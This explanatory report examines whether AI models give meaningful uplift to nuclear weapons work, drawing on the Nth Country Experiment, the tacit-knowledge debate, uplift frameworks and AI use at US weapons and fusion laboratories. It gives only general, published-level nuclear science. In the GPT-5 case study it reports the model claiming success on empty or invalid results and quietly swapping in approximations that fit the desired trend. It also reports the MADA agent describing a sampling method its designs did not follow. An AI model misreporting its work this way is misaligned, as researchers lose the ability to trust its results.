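# AI and nuclear proliferation: whether AI can speed up weapons-relevant science, and the evidence

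## Nuclear weapons, nuclear energy and what they share

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to new states or groups. Nine states have the weapons today. Much of the science and equipment needed to make them is also used in power stations, hospitals and fusion laboratories, so an AI system that helps a student with reactor physics might also help someone trying to build a bomb. There is more argument than measurement about how much it might help, whom it might help, and at which step. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) found little systematic academic work on language models and the spread of nuclear weapons; much of the scholarship on AI and nuclear risk deals instead with nuclear command. Secrecy also limits the published evidence. Under the *AI-Nuclear Workstream* of the Frontier Model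 Forum, a joint effort of leading AI companies, experts review material before any of it becomes public, because a paper on how AI might help create a nuclear threat could itself be a hazard.

### Nuclear weapons and radiological devices

When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other atoms nearby. Materials that can keep such a chain reaction going are called fissile, and the most important are certain isotopes (variants) of uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the difference between a power station and a bomb as one of speed, since a reactor releases fission energy slowly and a bomb releases it all at once.

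A radiological device spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. It can use materials such as radioactive cobalt and caesium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction but can still irradiate and contaminate. The familiar example is the dirty bomb, which combines an ordinary explosive with radioactive material. According to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian regulator, the explosive in most dirty bombs would hurt people more than the radiation would, and a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. A dirty bomb can cause panic, contaminate property and require an expensive clean-up.

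The materials for a dirty bomb are also far easier to obtain than those for a nuclear weapon. Hospitals, building sites and research laboratories use radioactive sources, and the NRC and its partner states administer more than 22,000 licences for them, though the vast majority of these materials would be no use in a dirty bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2016) nonetheless describes a radiological attack as far more likely than a nuclear one, because the materials are abundant and often poorly secured.

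AI developers tend to group radiological and nuclear dangers under one heading, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). This is convenient, but it makes the two easy to confuse, even though a model that helps someone plan the misuse of a radioactive source has not brought anyone closer to a nuclear weapon.

### Why the material costs so much

A nuclear weapon needs weapons-usable material, either highly enriched uranium or suitable separated plutonium. Neither can be mined. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, the wrong isotope for a weapon, so enrichment is needed to raise the share of uranium-235. The plutonium forms in reactors and has to be chemically separated from highly radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing.

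Enrichment and reprocessing are both expensive. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars at least, even for a state that starts with stolen designs. Rich and experienced countries can also fail at it. In 1999 the United States abandoned a domestic laser enrichment programme after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion. About ten years ago, Acton counted seventy-one states, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities, but only fifteen states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

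Turning nuclear material into a deliverable weapon, the last stage of a programme, leaves fewer traces than producing the material. Allison and Herzog point out that this work can happen in small laboratories, whereas enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large buildings. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore mostly watch the material, and many experts hold that material, rather than knowledge, is the main barrier to a bomb.

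### Where civilian work meets weapons work

Nuclear technology is dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Acton notes that it was developed for weapons first and put to peaceful uses later. The wartime Manhattan Project made the United States the first country to operate a reactor, separate plutonium and enrich uranium.

The nuclear industry needs enrichment because most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. But a centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that sorts isotopes by weight, can serve a fuel supplier or a weapons programme. The National Academies' *Workshop Context* uses centrifuges as an example of a wider problem, which is that much of what a country needs for a nuclear power plant, including expertise, could also be the foundation of a weapons programme. Reprocessing is easier to forgo, because a country can run reactors and dispose of the spent fuel directly.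 The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers direct disposal more economical, and most states have decided against reprocessing.

Reactor physics and fusion research overlap with weapons work less visibly, through equations and software. Acton writes that computer codes that model reactor cores, plasma (gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms) or the passage of radiation through matter "may be adaptable" to nuclear weapons studies under certain conditions. Energy researchers have long tried to generate power from fusion, the joining of light atoms. Thermonuclear weapons also get some of their energy from fusion, which they ignite with a fission explosion.

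Reactor codes and weapons codes are different, but they overlap. An AI model can work on this overlap directly because the overlap consists of mathematics and programs, whereas a centrifuge hall has to be physically built. Ordinary industrial parts raise a further difficulty because some, such as certain pressure gauges, can be used in both centrifuge plants and other industries. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some of the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use.

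### The IAEA and the NNSA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries develop peaceful nuclear energy and checks that they keep it peaceful. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which are the agency's inspections and accounting. The accounting works because the amount of each isotope stays the same outside a reactor. Whatever goes into an enrichment plant must therefore come out as product or waste, and a shortfall gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. Measurements are never exact, though, and inspectors check only a sample, so they get statistical confidence rather than certainty. They also cannot physically stop a state from using its material in a weapon, which is why specialists often compare the system to a burglar alarm.

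IAEA safeguards failed to detect Iraq's extensive secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light only in 1991. The agency then gained broader inspection powers in states that consented to them. The NPT forbids building nuclear weapons but does not address enrichment and reprocessing, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses, so a state can go a long way towards a weapon without breaking the treaty. Diplomacy has not closed these gaps. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, and US and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme had not succeeded by the time Perry World House published *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

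The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. It can therefore use secret knowledge that AI companies lack to judge whether a model's answer about weapons is harmless, wrong or dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned to the NNSA because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company has trouble assessing the risk alone.

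### Who might use AI, and for what

Whether AI can help depends heavily on what the user already has.

A state with a nuclear weapons programme already has the material, designs, records of past work and trained staff, so a public chatbot is unlikely to teach its weapons physicists any secrets. AI could help such a state mostly by speeding up simulation, design studies and routine programming. Allison and Herzog go further, suggesting that AI could help established nuclear powers develop new kinds of warhead. None of this gives nuclear weapons to a new state, but many analysts and officials, particularly from the Global South, also count improvements to existing arsenals as proliferation.

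For a state seeking a weapon, outside expertise could matter much more. Such a state has money, territory and engineers, and perhaps a civilian fuel cycle, but it has never built a bomb and has good reason to fear discovery. Lack of know-how has constrained such states before. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enriched uranium with centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. AI might be another way to get some of that expertise. How a state would use it depends on its strategy. Allison and Herzog use political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging (building up lawful civilian capability and putting off the decision), hiding (pursuing the weapon in secret) and sprinting (racing for it openly). A hedging state can use AI openly, like any other nuclear operator, while a hiding state would value anything that let it employ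 fewer specialists or buy less abroad.

Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond a non-state actor, meaning a person or group without a government's resources. They allow that such a group might build a crude device from public information, which leaves access to nuclear material as the chief obstacle. If the information is already public, a model that explains the physics more clearly changes rather little. It is more useful to ask whether AI makes it easier to steal material, sabotage a nuclear plant or misuse a radioactive source.

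### Two kinds of AI

General language models learn from enormous quantities of text and can explain, calculate and write code on almost any subject. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and letting it carry out a task of many steps. Specialist models do one job, and engineers train them on measurements or on the output of physics simulations. For example, a specialist model can learn to predict the results of a slow reactor-core simulation in a fraction of the time the simulation takes. These models' predictions become unreliable outside the range of their training data.

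The difference matters because of who can get hold of what. Anyone can open a chatbot. A specialist model for weapons design would need data from weapons simulations or tests, and governments guard those closely. (The line blurs once an agent can run simulation software for itself.)

Allison and Herzog also see an economic difference. Companies build task-specific AI where a market exists, and proliferators are a small market. But the same companies push general models to master mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning because broad skill brings in revenue, and this may unintentionally produce some weapons-relevant ability. Their account of the incentives seems right. How well skill in open science carries over to weapons problems is an empirical question, and Allison and Herzog offer an argument about it but no measurements.

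### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools such as a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for non-experts, and its comparison group has ordinary internet access through a search engine.

Baking bread is a harmless way to illustrate uplift, using invented numbers. Suppose that a hundred people who have never baked use a search engine, and seventy of them produce a decent loaf. Another hundred have a search engine and an AI model, and seventy-five succeed. The uplift from the model is five percentage points. The model's ability to recite a flawless recipe is not evidence of uplift, because the web is full of flawless recipes. If the first group had worked with no help at all, perhaps only thirty would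 have succeeded, and the measured uplift would have been forty-five points, nine times as large. The result depends just as much on who is tested, since nearly all professional bakers would succeed with or without the model.

An impressive answer from a model is evidence of uplift only if someone has checked what the same person could have done without it. Defining uplift by comparison with public tools suits a non-state actor, whose alternative is a search engine. The same comparison is a poor measure of what AI would add at a weapons laboratory, which has its own secret library and codes.

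### The concern and the doubts

The most serious worry is that AI could replace the scarce specialists a weapons programme needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. In the worst case Allison and Herzog consider, frontier systems might rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, even in tacit knowledge (skill gained by practice that is hard to write down). States previously put off by the difficulty of building a bomb might then think it feasible.

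Sceptics answer that no model can supply weapons-usable material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) identifies access to that material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so one trained without nuclear secrets cannot reveal any. The scholar Montgomery, whose work Allison and Herzog discuss, doubts that states could easily absorb AI into their nuclear programmes.

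These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different threats. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned with theft and sabotage at civilian facilities, while Allison and Herzog are concerned mainly with governments, which can pay for an enrichment plant but may not have enough people to run it. Khlaaf's point is a strong response to the fear that a chatbot will leak a secret, but a weaker one to the concern that a model could solve a problem using published science or help an engineer find the fault in a machine he has already built.

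## General knowledge and operational assistance

Most tests of AI models and most rules about them separate general knowledge from operational assistance. General knowledge is published science and history that explains how something works. Operational assistance is help fitted to one person's harmful project, such as planning it, troubleshooting it or choosing between options. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, draws roughly this line. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level assistance in creating a nuclear weapon, but excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

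The line between general knowledge and operational assistance is hard to measure. Gupta and colleagues tried to distinguish guidance that someone could act on from passive information. They count a conversation as instructional if one of the model's answers contains both an instruction word, such as "procedure" or "steps", and a technical word, such as "gram" or "kelvin". A set of steps for making jam, with the sugar in grams, would count. The test can therefore detect instructions, but not whether they fit anyone's project.

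### A scale of help

General knowledge and operational assistance are easier to understand as two ends of a scale. If someone wants to build a timber footbridge over a garden stream, a model could help in six ways, each more closely involved in the project than the last.

1. It can state a published fact, such as the strength of a certain grade of timber. A library has the same figure in a table, so the model saves only a few minutes.
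2. It can explain the fact. The stiffness of a rectangular beam grows with the cube of its depth, so doubling the depth makes it eight times as stiff, while doubling the width only makes it twice as stiff. Any engineering textbook covers this. The model adds the chance to keep asking until the point is clear.
3. It can combine scattered sources. Timber tables, flood records and building rules are in different places, and the builder may not know that some of them exist. A library may hold them all, but the builder has to find them, decide which ones matter and notice where they conflict.
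4. It can fit a plan to one person's means. This builder has eleven planks, a hand saw and a soft left bank. No book contains a plan for this particular bridge.
5. It can correct that person's errors. The half-built bridge twists when someone walks on it, the builder sends a photograph, and the model suggests adding diagonal bracing. Without the model, the builder would need a neighbour who knew carpentry.
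6. It can carry out tasks as an agent. It runs the load calculation, orders the bolts and revises the cutting list when a delivery comes up short. The builder gets labour as well as advice, and may never understand the calculation.

Stating and explaining facts counts as general knowledge. The last three kinds of help count as operational assistance when the project is harmful. Combining sources could count as either, which causes problems later.

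The scale measures how specific the help is, not how good it is. A plan fitted to the builder's project can still fail because its beams are too thin. The value of the help also depends on the user. A structural engineer would gain little from the explanation but might be glad to hand over the ordering. Gupta and colleagues separate two of these kinds of help, measuring what a model adds when it helps write a plan from scratch and when it helps improve a plan that someone has already made alone.

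### The Nth Country Experiment

An experiment from the 1960s shows how far people could get with public sources and no AI. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only open literature. They were to play the scientists of the "Nth country", a term analysts then used for whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified US records, has collected what the government has released about the experiment.

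David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a "credible" weapon with a militarily significant explosive force, one that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. The laboratory provided unclassified computing and technical support, and told them to avoid contact with secret information. It also cut them off from its weapons designers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because managers worried that an expert might reveal something with a raised eyebrow.

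That precaution is relevant to AI because a user can learn from a model which of his ideas are wrong. Livermore took care to withhold this kind of feedback, treating it as a leak even though it contains no document and hardly any words. In the footbridge example, the equivalent of the raised eyebrow is the neighbour's wince at the beams.

The work took about three years instead of the one the laboratory expected. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Department of Energy reviewers have blacked out the summary report's major conclusions and nearly all of the design. In the surviving text, the designers judge their fission weapon credible without a test explosion, but say they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told officials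 that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that the device, if built, would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain wrote a critique that forms part of the original report. The Nuclear Museum cites it as an example of expert doubt, but so much of it is redacted that outsiders cannot tell how serious their objections were. The physicists had chosen the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and in one surviving remark Eby and Germain pointed out that a real government might have wanted quicker results.

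The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone does not keep capable physicists from designing a bomb on paper. It is unclear how far this applies to less capable people. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs, the three also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research. An AI model would change this assessment if it could replace some of that talent or shorten the three years of work. Being able to explain the published physics well does not show that a model could do either.

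The paper design also left most of the work undone. An appendix to the report assumes that the imaginary country has laboratories and component factories, and names plutonium production as the major expense. It estimates that a typical plant would cost $60 million in the money of the day and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Nobody built any of this. According to accounts of the experiment, the design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but none tried, so the experiment cannot show how many attempts one would have needed.

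### The tacit-knowledge argument

The experiment seems to clash with a well-known argument that weapons work is much harder than its documents suggest. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. By their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore copy and send in a document. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later generation would have to go through something like the original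 invention again.

According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory made room for thirty-eight physicists and assistants and a few secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some physicists had expected the bomb to be easy to make once they had the nuclear material, but much of the growth came from practical jobs they had taken for granted.

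Countries that already had detailed knowledge of the American atomic bomb still took years to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design in June 1945. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed.

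None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war and the Livermore designers had deliberately chosen novel designs and materials. But good documents repeatedly saved less time than one would expect. This is also compatible with the Nth Country result, since the three physicists already had years of training and stopped at a paper design. Frank himself told the people he briefed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

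MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, and they thought South Africa had to some extent done so. Dennis similarly argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme, but that the programme will fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

These arguments predate AI models that can examine a photograph of a botched part and suggest what went wrong. How much such models matter depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Some is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it, such as a foreman's remark that the drill is running too fast. Models can offer plenty of similar advice, because engineers have written it in manuals and forums about ordinary machines. Other tacit knowledge consists of manual skill or the memory of results from many earlier attempts. Weapons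 designers' judgement seems to be mostly of this second kind. Dennis estimates that a US laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that even their largest computer codes did not remove the need for judgement.

A model can learn from such experience only if someone has recorded it. Bajema and Zarka (2025) make this the central point of *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study that combined a survey of weapons experts with interviews and a workshop. They argue that today's AI tools can directly affect a part of weapons work only once someone has turned it into data or automated it with machines that AI can improve. This gives some protection, though perhaps only temporarily. Dennis describes how a standard method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden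 hands" in each laboratory, but is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. Bajema and Zarka expect digitally controlled tools such as 3D printers to carry more of AI's output into the physical world.

AI coaching can replace some of the teaching in a weapons programme, but practice still requires equipment and material. The programme needs specialised machines and, eventually, nuclear material that is too scarce to use up in training.

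This reply is persuasive for a small group with nothing to practise on, but weaker for a state with a nuclear industry and few experienced people, because a good coach would reduce the costs that Dennis lists. Bajema and Zarka title their outlook on nuclear weapons "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which fits this reading. Their outlook rests on expert judgement because, as they say, there are few historical cases or robust datasets to work from.

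### Stewart's framework

Someone still has to decide which kinds of help a public model should refuse. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, offers a way to think about it. Ian Stewart works on nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, and he starts from the premise that consumer chatbots should not contribute to the spread of these weapons. He promises four questions about any piece of help and then lists five:

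- Can the model produce relevant output at all?
- Does it do something new, or repackage what is already online? Stewart asks here whether it can pass on tacit knowledge.
- Is it reasonable and proportionate to expect the developer to block the output?
- Does the law, such as export control, forbid it?
- How practical is control, given that some models are open for anyone to download?

Producing a nuclear weapon involves many stages, from mining uranium to manufacturing the device, and each needs its own know-how. Stewart therefore describes five ways a model could help at any stage, and leaves the details of each technology to later work. The last column below matches these ways to the scale of help.

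| Route | Stewart's view in February 2024 | Closest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming a production process | Probably available in books and online, so blocking it would usually be disproportionate | Combining sources |
| Technical assistance | Models could diagnose faults from text logs, and might soon use images and video | Correcting errors |
| Code for design and simulation | Likely to be one of the main areas of real help | Fitting a plan, or acting as an agent |
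| Designing parts | Models appeared unable to produce working designs | Fitting a plan |
| Sending parts for manufacture | Not yet possible | Acting as an agent |

His example of technical assistance is harmless, a machinist asking why a metal part has a flawed finish. For simulation, he expected models to operate existing engineering software at first, and perhaps replace it later. He pointed to his own cover picture, which an image generator had filled with gibberish text, as evidence that models could not yet design real objects.

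Some of these judgements are out of date, since general models now routinely accept photographs and agents can run engineering software. Stewart warned that the protection provided by the models' own weaknesses might vanish, even rapidly. His questions remain more useful than his answers. The one about proportion is especially useful, because a model that refused all questions about reactor physics would deny help to many engineers to hinder very few criminals.

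The framework has no way to measure how much AI helps, and Gupta and colleagues note that it does not include a controlled trial with people. It also considers the five routes one at a time, whereas a real project would use several together. A user who gets a production process from brainstorming, then code to simulate one of its steps, then advice on why the simulation fails, has received more help than the three answers would give separately.

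### The aggregation problem

Stewart would not restrict most brainstorming because the information is probably public already. But public facts that are harmless alone may together reveal something that none of them reveals separately, which is known as the aggregation problem. For example, a reporter might be able to work out that two companies are planning a merger from three facts that aren't secret: the companies have hired the same law firm, both chief executives have cancelled their holidays, and a hotel between their offices has let its conference floor for a week.

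In the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists designed a nuclear weapon using only open publications. They still needed security clearances, because the law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the moment they wrote it. According to the National Security Archive, government reviewers even blacked out the bibliography, although every item on it was unclassified. The reviewers were evidently protecting the selection, since the list would show which publications, out of a vast open literature, the designers had found worth consulting.

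Confirming information can reveal as much as selecting it. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, and MacKenzie notes that it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

Language models make it easier to aggregate information because they can search widely, summarise a hundred papers and point out where the papers disagree. This is one of their most useful functions for honest researchers. But they also make mistakes, and a user without expertise may be unable to tell a sound synthesis from a plausible but flawed one. The danger therefore depends on how reliably a model can choose between sources, and its score on questions with a single textbook answer is poor evidence of that.

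A reviewer who checks one answer at a time may find only general knowledge, even when the answers together amount to a plan. Checking the whole series helps, but a student writing a literature review may ask many of the same questions in the same order. Similarly, it is unclear whether the California law's exclusion for public information covers an unpublished synthesis of public statements from forty open papers. Compiling scattered public details about nuclear facilities raises the same problem.

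The NNSA's specialists are better placed to recognise dangerous combinations, but they cannot publish a precise list of them because it would save an adversary much of the work.

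## How AI is used in weapons laboratories, fusion research and reactor design

The best evidence that AI speeds up nuclear science comes from people who already have the data, computer codes and facilities, most of them at US government laboratories. Their published results are a fair guide to what AI adds to a mature programme, but a poorer guide to what it would add for a newcomer with few of these resources.

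### OpenAI and the weapons laboratories

Three US laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, do the science behind the country's nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at all three, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). These models work through a problem in steps before answering. The stated purposes of the agreement included protecting the power grid and treating disease. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* also lists a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and reports that OpenAI staff with security clearances were to review selected uses.

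Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running there, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. The announced uses include research on how plutonium ages, which matters for keeping old warheads in service.

On 1 December 2025 the NNSA asked for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". Later that month OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a framework for sharing expertise, with fusion as one possible area and projects left to later agreements.

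None of these announcements includes a measured gain. Two executives at OpenAI, a supplier to the laboratories, have described what they hope AI will do. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, said at Los Alamos that work that once took years could happen in months. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told laboratory scientists that he hoped AI would make them "10 times or 100 times more effective", according to OpenAI. The laboratories may well have measured gains in classified work, in which case the public record understates what AI does for weapons work.

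### Fusion as a window on the methods

The laboratories publish far more about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers implode a millimetre-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until the atoms fuse. If the first reactions heat the surrounding fuel enough to spread the burn, the capsule ignites. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore first achieved ignition on 5 December 2022.

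*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction*, a set of slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), lists three uses for ignition: clean energy, basic science and stockpile stewardship, which means keeping existing warheads reliable without test explosions. Outsiders can therefore learn from fusion papers how weapons scientists use AI on the problems that the laboratories are willing to discuss.

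### How a surrogate model works

A surrogate model is a specialist model that imitates a slow physics simulation quickly enough for a designer to try thousands of variations. Researchers run the simulation many times with different inputs, then train a neural network to predict the results from the inputs. They can then use the network instead of the simulation for most calculations.

Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, describe a surrogate model that takes about two microseconds to predict what a fusion code computes in about five minutes. That is roughly 150 million times faster, not counting the time needed to train it. For a design with five adjustable dimensions, the team typically needs about 3,000 simulation runs to produce the training data. Run one after another, these would take more than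 ten days, although a supercomputer can do many at once. Training the network then takes another hour. The surrogate therefore saves time overall only if its users need a great many predictions.

Like other specialist models, a surrogate is unreliable outside the range of its training data. Suppose someone trains one on a kettle whose water starts at 20°C and reaches 40, 60 and 80°C after one, two and three minutes. The surrogate correctly predicts 70°C at two and a half minutes. At six minutes it predicts 140°C, which looks just as precise but is wrong because the training data never included boiling.

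A surrogate trained on simulations also learns any errors in the simulation code's physics, so its predictions can differ from how a real capsule behaves. Livermore has tried to correct for this with experimental results, and *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a forecast for the first ignition shot. According to Imperial College London's notice for a talk on the work, *Predicting fusion ignition*, the forecast a week before the experiment gave around a 50 per cent chance of ignition, much higher than for any previous design.

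One success is weak evidence that a forecast of even odds was accurate. The method's more impressive result was ranking this design far above its predecessors, none of which had released more fusion energy than the laser delivered. The forecast also depended on data from past shots, which only an institution with a giant laser could have collected.

### Agents that run simulations

A surrogate still needs someone to choose the inputs, run the code and interpret the results. Shachar and colleagues, who work at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, gave these jobs to a group of language-model agents called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, or MADA. A typical cycle goes like this:

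1. A human designer states a goal in ordinary English, and a planning agent divides it into tasks.
2. A simulation agent edits the input file, which tells the physics code what to simulate.
3. A job-management agent sends the runs to a supercomputer, watches them and restarts any that fail.
4. A design agent reads the results. It can request more runs, or train a surrogate and examine the surrogate's plots.
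5. The design agent proposes new designs, and the cycle starts again.

Each agent can use only a fixed set of tools. Shachar and colleagues found this more reliable than letting the agents write and run code freely.

In one demonstration, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026), MADA turned a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a written request into a complete input file, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new design. In the test Shachar and colleagues describe in most detail, the agent tried twenty designs in each of nine rounds, using the surrogate to judge them. The best design in the first round would not have burned, but by the ninth round all twenty were past the ignition threshold.

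This shows that an agent can operate the whole workflow, but not that it is faster than the alternatives. Nine rounds of twenty make 180 designs, and simulating them all directly would have taken far fewer runs than the 3,000 used to train the surrogate, though the surrogate remains available for later questions, which may justify the extra runs. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional optimisation program would also have succeeded, but they prefer the agent because it is flexible and a designer can discuss the search with it. They don't report how long a human team would take to do the same job.

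In the published exchanges, MADA's stated plan was to choose its first twenty designs by a standard sampling method that shuffles the values of each dimension so that the trials cover the range evenly. But in the first ten designs it listed, all five layers of the capsule get thicker together, starting from the minimum for each. An expert would notice this immediately, but a beginner would probably read the correct description of the method and miss that the designs don't follow it.

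MADA's design ignited only in simulation. Shachar and colleagues say researchers would have to calibrate the models against experiments, estimate the uncertainties and check the predictions against measurements before using such designs at a real facility. Livermore is also running automated design searches on El Capitan, the NNSA's largest supercomputer. Kustowski's *Robust optimization of the ICF design on El Capitan* gives the initial objective as finding new designs or confirming established ones, so the search could meet its objective without improving on human designers' existing work.

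### Six hours with GPT-5

The largest published claim of a speed-up comes from Brian Spears, a Livermore physicist who also led the ignition forecast. His account appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI. Spears wanted a simplified model of how a fusion burn spreads from hot fuel into cold fuel. He asked GPT-5 Pro to set up the equations, write the program and search for the conditions under which the burn spreads fastest.

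He finished in about six hours and estimated that the same work would have taken a month or two with two very good postdoctoral researchers. He rounded this to a reduction from six person-months to six person-hours, "a compression of about a factor of 1000".

The arithmetic doesn't support that factor. A working month is about 160 hours, so six person-months are about 960 hours, which is 160 times as long as six hours. Even counting all 24 hours of each day, the factor would be only about 730. If the team had needed one month instead of two, it would be 80. All these figures rest on Spears's guess at how long the project would have taken the slow way, which nobody tried. A speedup of 80 to 160 times would still be remarkable, but the evidence for it is one expert's impression of one small project that he chose himself.

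Spears found that GPT-5 set up the physics well and in minutes wrote a program that he thinks would have taken him a few working days. But he called it a "bad designer". It reported success when its results were empty, noisy or invalid, and it sometimes replaced a detailed calculation with an approximation that followed the trend he wanted. When he challenged a bad result, it often found a sophisticated fix. He concluded that the user has to be a very confident physicist to know when to push back and when to stop.

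His text describes a calculation that spreads the fusion energy over some distance from where the reactions release it. The program printed at the end, which he presents as the complete code behind the main plot, defines a function for that distance but never calls it. The wrong version may have been printed, or he may have missed one of the shortcuts he warns about.

### How often the models are wrong

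*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving an error rate than one physicist's experience can. The team, from Los Alamos and the chip company Nvidia, wrote 250 questions on fusion and related physics, and had 22 models answer each one three times without access to the internet or the literature. Three language models then marked each answer against the experts' own, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. A critical error, such as a wrong equation or mishandled units, limited an answer to 40 per cent of the marks even if the final number was right.

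The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 69.2 out of 100. Every model did worst on numerical calculations, where the top score was 58.9 and the judges found critical errors in 58 to 71 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The models did better at deriving formulas and explaining results, so someone who judged them by their explanations would overestimate their ability to calculate.

These figures warrant some caution, partly because two of the three judges were also among the models tested. Radha and colleagues agreed with all thirty of the judges' assessments they checked, but that is a small sample, and they report no score for human physicists. The models also worked from memory. An agent with a programming environment can check its own arithmetic, though it would still need to pick the right equation.

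The same team tested whether extra training on fusion helps by training a mid-sized open model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on about a million worked questions. The resulting model, Prospero, scored 10.7 points higher than the original, rising from about 30 to about 40, but it still scored far below general models that had received no such training. It also did worse than the original model on 53 of the 250 questions.

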